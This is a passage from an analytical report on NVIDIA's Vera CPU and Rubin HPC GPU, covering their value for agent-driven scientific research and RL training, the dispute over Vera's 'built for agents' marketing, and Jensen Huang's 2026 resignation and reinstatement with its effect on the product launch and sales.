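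Most discoveries also need a laboratory test. Suppose the agent in the invented example sends its best candidate to a laboratory after every 20 cycles, and the test takes a day. The faster simulation cuts the whole round from 34 hours to 28.4, a speedup of only about 20%. If every candidate needed a one-day test, the speedup would be about 1%.

Some fields have no good simulations to speed up. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* notes that there are no robust simulation models for making solid materials, so researchers rely on data from past experiments. An agent in these fields has to use the laboratory in every cycle.

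Robots can shorten that wait. Researchers at North Carolina State University built Rainbow, which searches for quantum-dot recipes by running real experiments (NC State, 2025). A user chooses a property, such as the color of the emitted light, and the number of experiments to run. Rainbow's robots then make each batch and measure its light, and machine learning chooses the next recipe. Milad Abolhasani, who leads the work, says Rainbow does in days what would take human researchers years. Because Rainbow uses robotic experiments instead of simulations, and machine learning instead of a language model, a chip like Rubin HPC would add little.

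GPUs can still help by analyzing measurements as they arrive. NVIDIA's *Enabling Real-Time AI for Scientific Instruments with GPU-Native Data Acquisition* (2026) describes sending instrument data straight to a GPU so AI can adjust an experiment while it runs. An agent could stop a failing experiment after ten minutes instead of waiting a day for the result, but faster analysis won't shorten a six-hour reaction.

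### Vera in agent work

In this cycle, Vera mainly handles the CPU work between proposals. NVIDIA says Vera runs agents' sandboxes more than 1.8 times as fast as a competing chip when every core is busy. In a footnote, it identifies that chip only as "the latest x86 CPU", so a buyer can't tell whether it has 64 cores or 192.

Phoronix's spring benchmarks included compiling code and running databases, which agents also do. Vera led the AMD chip by an average of 10% in those tests, which would save about 16 seconds in the invented 30-minute cycle. Neither set of figures comes from a complete research cycle with a model, a sandbox and a simulation.

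CPU speed matters more to a company training agents than to a laboratory using them. In reinforcement learning, a model may make thousands of attempts at a task, and CPUs have to run the code from each attempt before the GPUs can update the model. If the GPUs work for 40 seconds and then wait 20 seconds for the CPUs, they are idle a third of the time. CPUs 1.8 times as fast would cut the wait to 11 seconds and let the same GPUs complete 17% more training rounds. GPUs cost far more than CPUs, so the faster CPUs could pay for themselves. Software can also reduce idle time by giving the GPUs other work during the wait.

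This explains why AI companies were Vera's first customers. They include the laboratories that received servers in May and Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. NVIDIA said in March that Cursor was adopting Vera for its coding agents.

### The dispute over "designed for agents"

NVIDIA has marketed Vera as a chip for agents since its launch. In its account of the first deliveries, NVIDIA calls the CPU "purpose-built" for an era in which models "move from answering to acting". Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume it predicted the agentic moment* that AMD has criticized NVIDIA, and to a lesser extent Arm, for claiming to have created a CPU designed for agents.

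NVIDIA replied to Roach two days after the SC26 announcements, saying that it had not foreseen the rise of agents while developing Vera and that the design came from "base principles" and "product intuition". The dates support this, since NVIDIA first named Vera in June 2024 and announced its 88 custom cores in March 2025, before most companies had begun to use coding agents. Engineers would have made the main design decisions even earlier.

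The reply is more believable than the marketing, and it concedes much of AMD's point. "Purpose-built for agents" is wrong if it means NVIDIA's engineers had agents in mind from the start. Vera can still suit agents, because they run compilers and Python scripts. These programs existed long before agents did, and they benefit from a core that is good at code with many branches.

NVIDIA argues that one fast core helps an agent more than several slow ones because the agent's steps depend on one another. For example, the agent can't correct a script until the script has run. Tom's Hardware found this plausible in July and compared agents to people using a PC, who also notice when a single task is slow. But its approval depended on agents continuing to work this way, and designers of server chips for other customers have good reasons to prioritize the number of cores.

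In the SPEC results from July, Vera scored 10.5 points per core. AMD's largest chip, with 192 smaller cores, would get about 6.3 per core at a score of 1,200. A task on one busy Vera core would then finish about 1.7 times as fast, while the AMD chip would complete about 30% more work in total. A company whose expensive GPUs sit idle until each answer arrives would prefer Vera. For thousands of agents that spend most of their time waiting for simulations, the AMD chip could be the better choice, depending on price and power.

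NVIDIA's head of CPUs also told Roach that memory bandwidth will be critical to future agents. The evidence for this is weaker for agents than for simulations. Compiling a program or running a short script usually depends more on the speed of the core and its caches than on memory bandwidth. Agents that search large datasets or start memory-bound simulations on the same CPU would benefit more from high bandwidth.

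## NVIDIA's change of chief executive and the launch

Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, was running the company when it announced the Vera rack and Rubin HPC. Jensen Huang, who co-founded NVIDIA in 1993, had resigned as president, chief executive and director on November 12, 2026, with immediate effect. He returned to all three posts on November 23, after the SC26 launch on November 16 and the quarterly earnings call on November 17.

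### From resignation to reinstatement

When NVIDIA announced the resignation, it made Kress interim chief executive and kept her as finance chief, a post she has held since 2013. Harvey C. Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. The announcement gave no reason for Huang's departure, but Jones told investors on November 17 that it followed "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct" (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, Huang had admitted being unfaithful to his wife. The same article said the New York Times had reported an allegation that China had recruited a woman he was involved with to spy on him, and that Huang has since said he does not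 believe it.

The board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. The Financial Times reported that directors had contacted Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, whose instruction set Vera uses. But the board said it was still choosing a search firm and had not formally engaged any candidates, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026). *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (Cameron, 2026) lists Ian Buck, the head of NVIDIA's HPC business, first among five possible successors.

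The search lasted less than two weeks. Hours before the earnings call, Huang said he would be "honored" to return, but Jones told investors on the call that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Six days later, the directors voted unanimously to bring him back (Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board said input from the US government had made it confident that Huang posed no national security risk (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*).

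### Whether the resignation led to the launch

NVIDIA had a motive to shift public attention in mid-November. By Stanciuc's account, its market value fell by about $600 billion between the start of the board's investigation and the resignation, and its shares then fell by up to another 10%. A product launch four days later could look like a response.

The dates make that very unlikely for the rack. NVIDIA first named Vera in June 2024, 29 months before the resignation, and had the chip in production by March 2026. The company was also already interested in scientific customers. In June, while Huang was still in charge, it presented the Vera Rubin platform as a basis for scientific supercomputers (Davison, 2026, *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science*). DKRZ's order for a machine with Vera CPUs became public on October 26, a few days before the first reports about Huang.

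SC takes place every November, and its organizers fix the city and the week years in advance, so NVIDIA didn't choose the date. Companies that sell supercomputers save announcements for the conference, and AMD used the same event to promote its own GPUs for science. NVIDIA had set the date of the earnings call before Huang left, according to its statement of November 12.

The preview of Rubin HPC is the only part of the launch that NVIDIA could plausibly have added late, because it needed no finished hardware and gave few specifications. But NVIDIA had an ordinary commercial reason to show the chip in 2026. Supercomputing centers order machines long before they use them. DKRZ, for example, signed in 2026 for a system that should start operating in 2028. A center now planning a machine for 2028 might choose AMD's MI430X if it didn't know that NVIDIA was developing a scientific GPU.

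Kress had four days in which she could have postponed the launch, but she let it go ahead. Her decision was consistent with Jones's expectation, stated when Huang resigned, that the product roadmap would continue "without interruption".

Press coverage can mention a Vera launch and Huang's troubles together without claiming a connection. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*, reports that NVIDIA announced another group of Vera products on December 1, the same day Huang testified to Congress behind closed doors, but does not link the two events.

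Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that NVIDIA's products arrive on schedule regardless of who is chief executive. He writes that a yearly release schedule depends on thousands of engineers and a supply chain planned years ahead. He adds that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

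This is a good explanation of why the SC26 launch went ahead, but the events of November are weak evidence for it. Kerravala points out that the quarter ended before Huang left, so its results can't show how NVIDIA performs without him. He gives more weight to the company's higher growth forecast. But customers and suppliers agreed to much of the business behind that forecast while Huang was in charge, and 11 days is too short for a new leader to affect a chip's development.

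### Vera's share of NVIDIA's sales

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, up 103% from a year earlier. Analysts had expected about $109 billion, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Kress raised the growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%, and NVIDIA's shares rose more than 4% in late trading.

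Coverage of the results includes two separate figures of $20 billion. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports the first, which is one quarter's revenue from the whole Vera Rubin platform, including the GPUs that make up most of the systems' value. The second is the revenue that Kress said in May she expected from CPUs over the whole year.

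| | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All of NVIDIA | Quarter | $115.8 billion |
| NVIDIA's data center business | Quarter | $107.6 billion |
| Vera Rubin platform | Quarter | $20 billion |
| NVIDIA's CPUs (expected) | Year | $20 billion |
| Intel's data center business (projected) | Year | $27.1 billion |

On the November call, Kress said CPU revenue could "more than double" next year. That would take it above $40 billion, well over what Martin projects for Intel's data center business this year. The comparison is rough because Intel's figure includes some products other than CPUs.

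Within NVIDIA, CPUs are still a small business. Hinchliffe reports that the higher growth forecast adds $20 billion or more to next year's revenue. If five percentage points of growth are worth at least $20 billion, this year's revenue must be at least:

$20 billion ÷ 0.05 = $400 billion

CPUs therefore bring in at most about 5% of NVIDIA's revenue this year. If CPU sales double while total revenue grows by 75%, their share will rise to just under 6%.

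Sales for scientific simulation are a small part of that again. Kress's CPU figures cover every kind of customer, and AI companies were the first to receive Vera. The €40 million contract for HLRE-5, the German climate computer, gives a sense of scale. NVIDIA's data center business had this much revenue per hour in the last quarter:

$107.6 billion ÷ (91 days × 24 hours) = $49 million

The whole HLRE-5 contract is worth about one hour of NVIDIA's data center sales. Bull will receive the money and pass only part of it on to NVIDIA. The 2,300 standalone CPUs in Los Alamos's Mission are a large order for a laboratory, but at a hypothetical price of $10,000 each, they would bring in $23 million, about 0.1% of NVIDIA's expected CPU revenue this year.

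The products announced on December 1 are for a bigger market. They are air-cooled servers that combine Vera with RTX Pro GPUs, and Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and other companies should have them available in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA says they run popular programs, including simulation and scientific software, up to 200 times as fast as x86 servers without GPUs. Any such gain must come mostly from the GPUs, so readers can learn almost nothing about Vera from the figure. Martin notes that NVIDIA did not publish a comparison with RTX Pro servers that use Intel or AMD CPUs, which is the comparison a buyer would need.

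C.R. Howdyshell, head of Advizex, which installs NVIDIA systems, told Martin that many businesses keep to the technical standards they set, and that Arm would be "a heavier lift initially". This is less of an obstacle for scientific users, who can usually recompile their programs.

### What a different chief executive could change

A new leader would have had little effect on the Vera rack. NVIDIA already makes the chip and the chassis, so canceling the rack would save little money and annoy customers who had planned around it.

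Rubin HPC is more exposed because NVIDIA still has two years of work and spending left on it. Money is unlikely to be the problem. If the chip cost $2 billion to develop, spread evenly over eight quarters, NVIDIA would spend $250 million per quarter. That is less than 3% of its operating expenses in the last quarter and about 0.3% of its $77.5 billion operating income.

Engineers, memory and manufacturing capacity are harder to find. Kerravala reports that NVIDIA's roadmap includes Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, in 2028. Rubin HPC would therefore arrive in the same year as a new flagship for a far larger market. If it uses the same type of memory as NVIDIA's AI GPUs, each Rubin HPC GPU will take memory that could have gone into a chip for an AI customer. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, lists memory costs and supply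 among the open questions about NVIDIA's growth. A chief executive who looked only at revenue would have a reason to delay Rubin HPC or limit its production.

The chief executive would probably make such a decision. John C. Coffee Jr., a corporate governance specialist at Columbia Law School, told Cameron that NVIDIA is an extraordinarily flat organization and that Huang seemed to have deliberately avoided creating a number two. In such a company, a small product line may depend heavily on one person's support.

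Kress said nothing in November to suggest that she wanted to cut back. In the results announcement she said "our roadmap is on track", and on the call she told investors that NVIDIA's ambition and its commitment to customers would not change. But these were general assurances from an interim leader to worried investors, and a laboratory can't judge from them how much priority Rubin HPC has.

Buck would have been a promising choice for scientific customers, and his appointment could have increased support for HPC at the top of the company rather than reducing it. He joined NVIDIA in 2004 and created CUDA, the software that made it practical to use GPUs for general calculation, including simulation. He also made the company's case for Vera and faster simulation at SC26.

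Huang's return makes a sudden change of direction less likely, since NVIDIA developed Vera and its plans for scientific computing under him. Rubin HPC may still not arrive as described, as NVIDIA changed its plans for Rubin CPX, and reportedly for Rubin Ultra, while Huang was chief executive.

His position may not be fully settled either. Trump welcomed the reinstatement but said NVIDIA should continue its internal investigation into whether it has complied with US export controls. Huang told Congress on December 1 that the company had "not sold restricted chips" to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. If the investigation or Congress finds otherwise, NVIDIA could face another change of leadership before Rubin HPC ships. A center that orders the GPU early could protect itself with a contract that sets a delivery date and a minimum memory bandwidth and FP64 speed, and lets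 it take a different chip if NVIDIA misses them.
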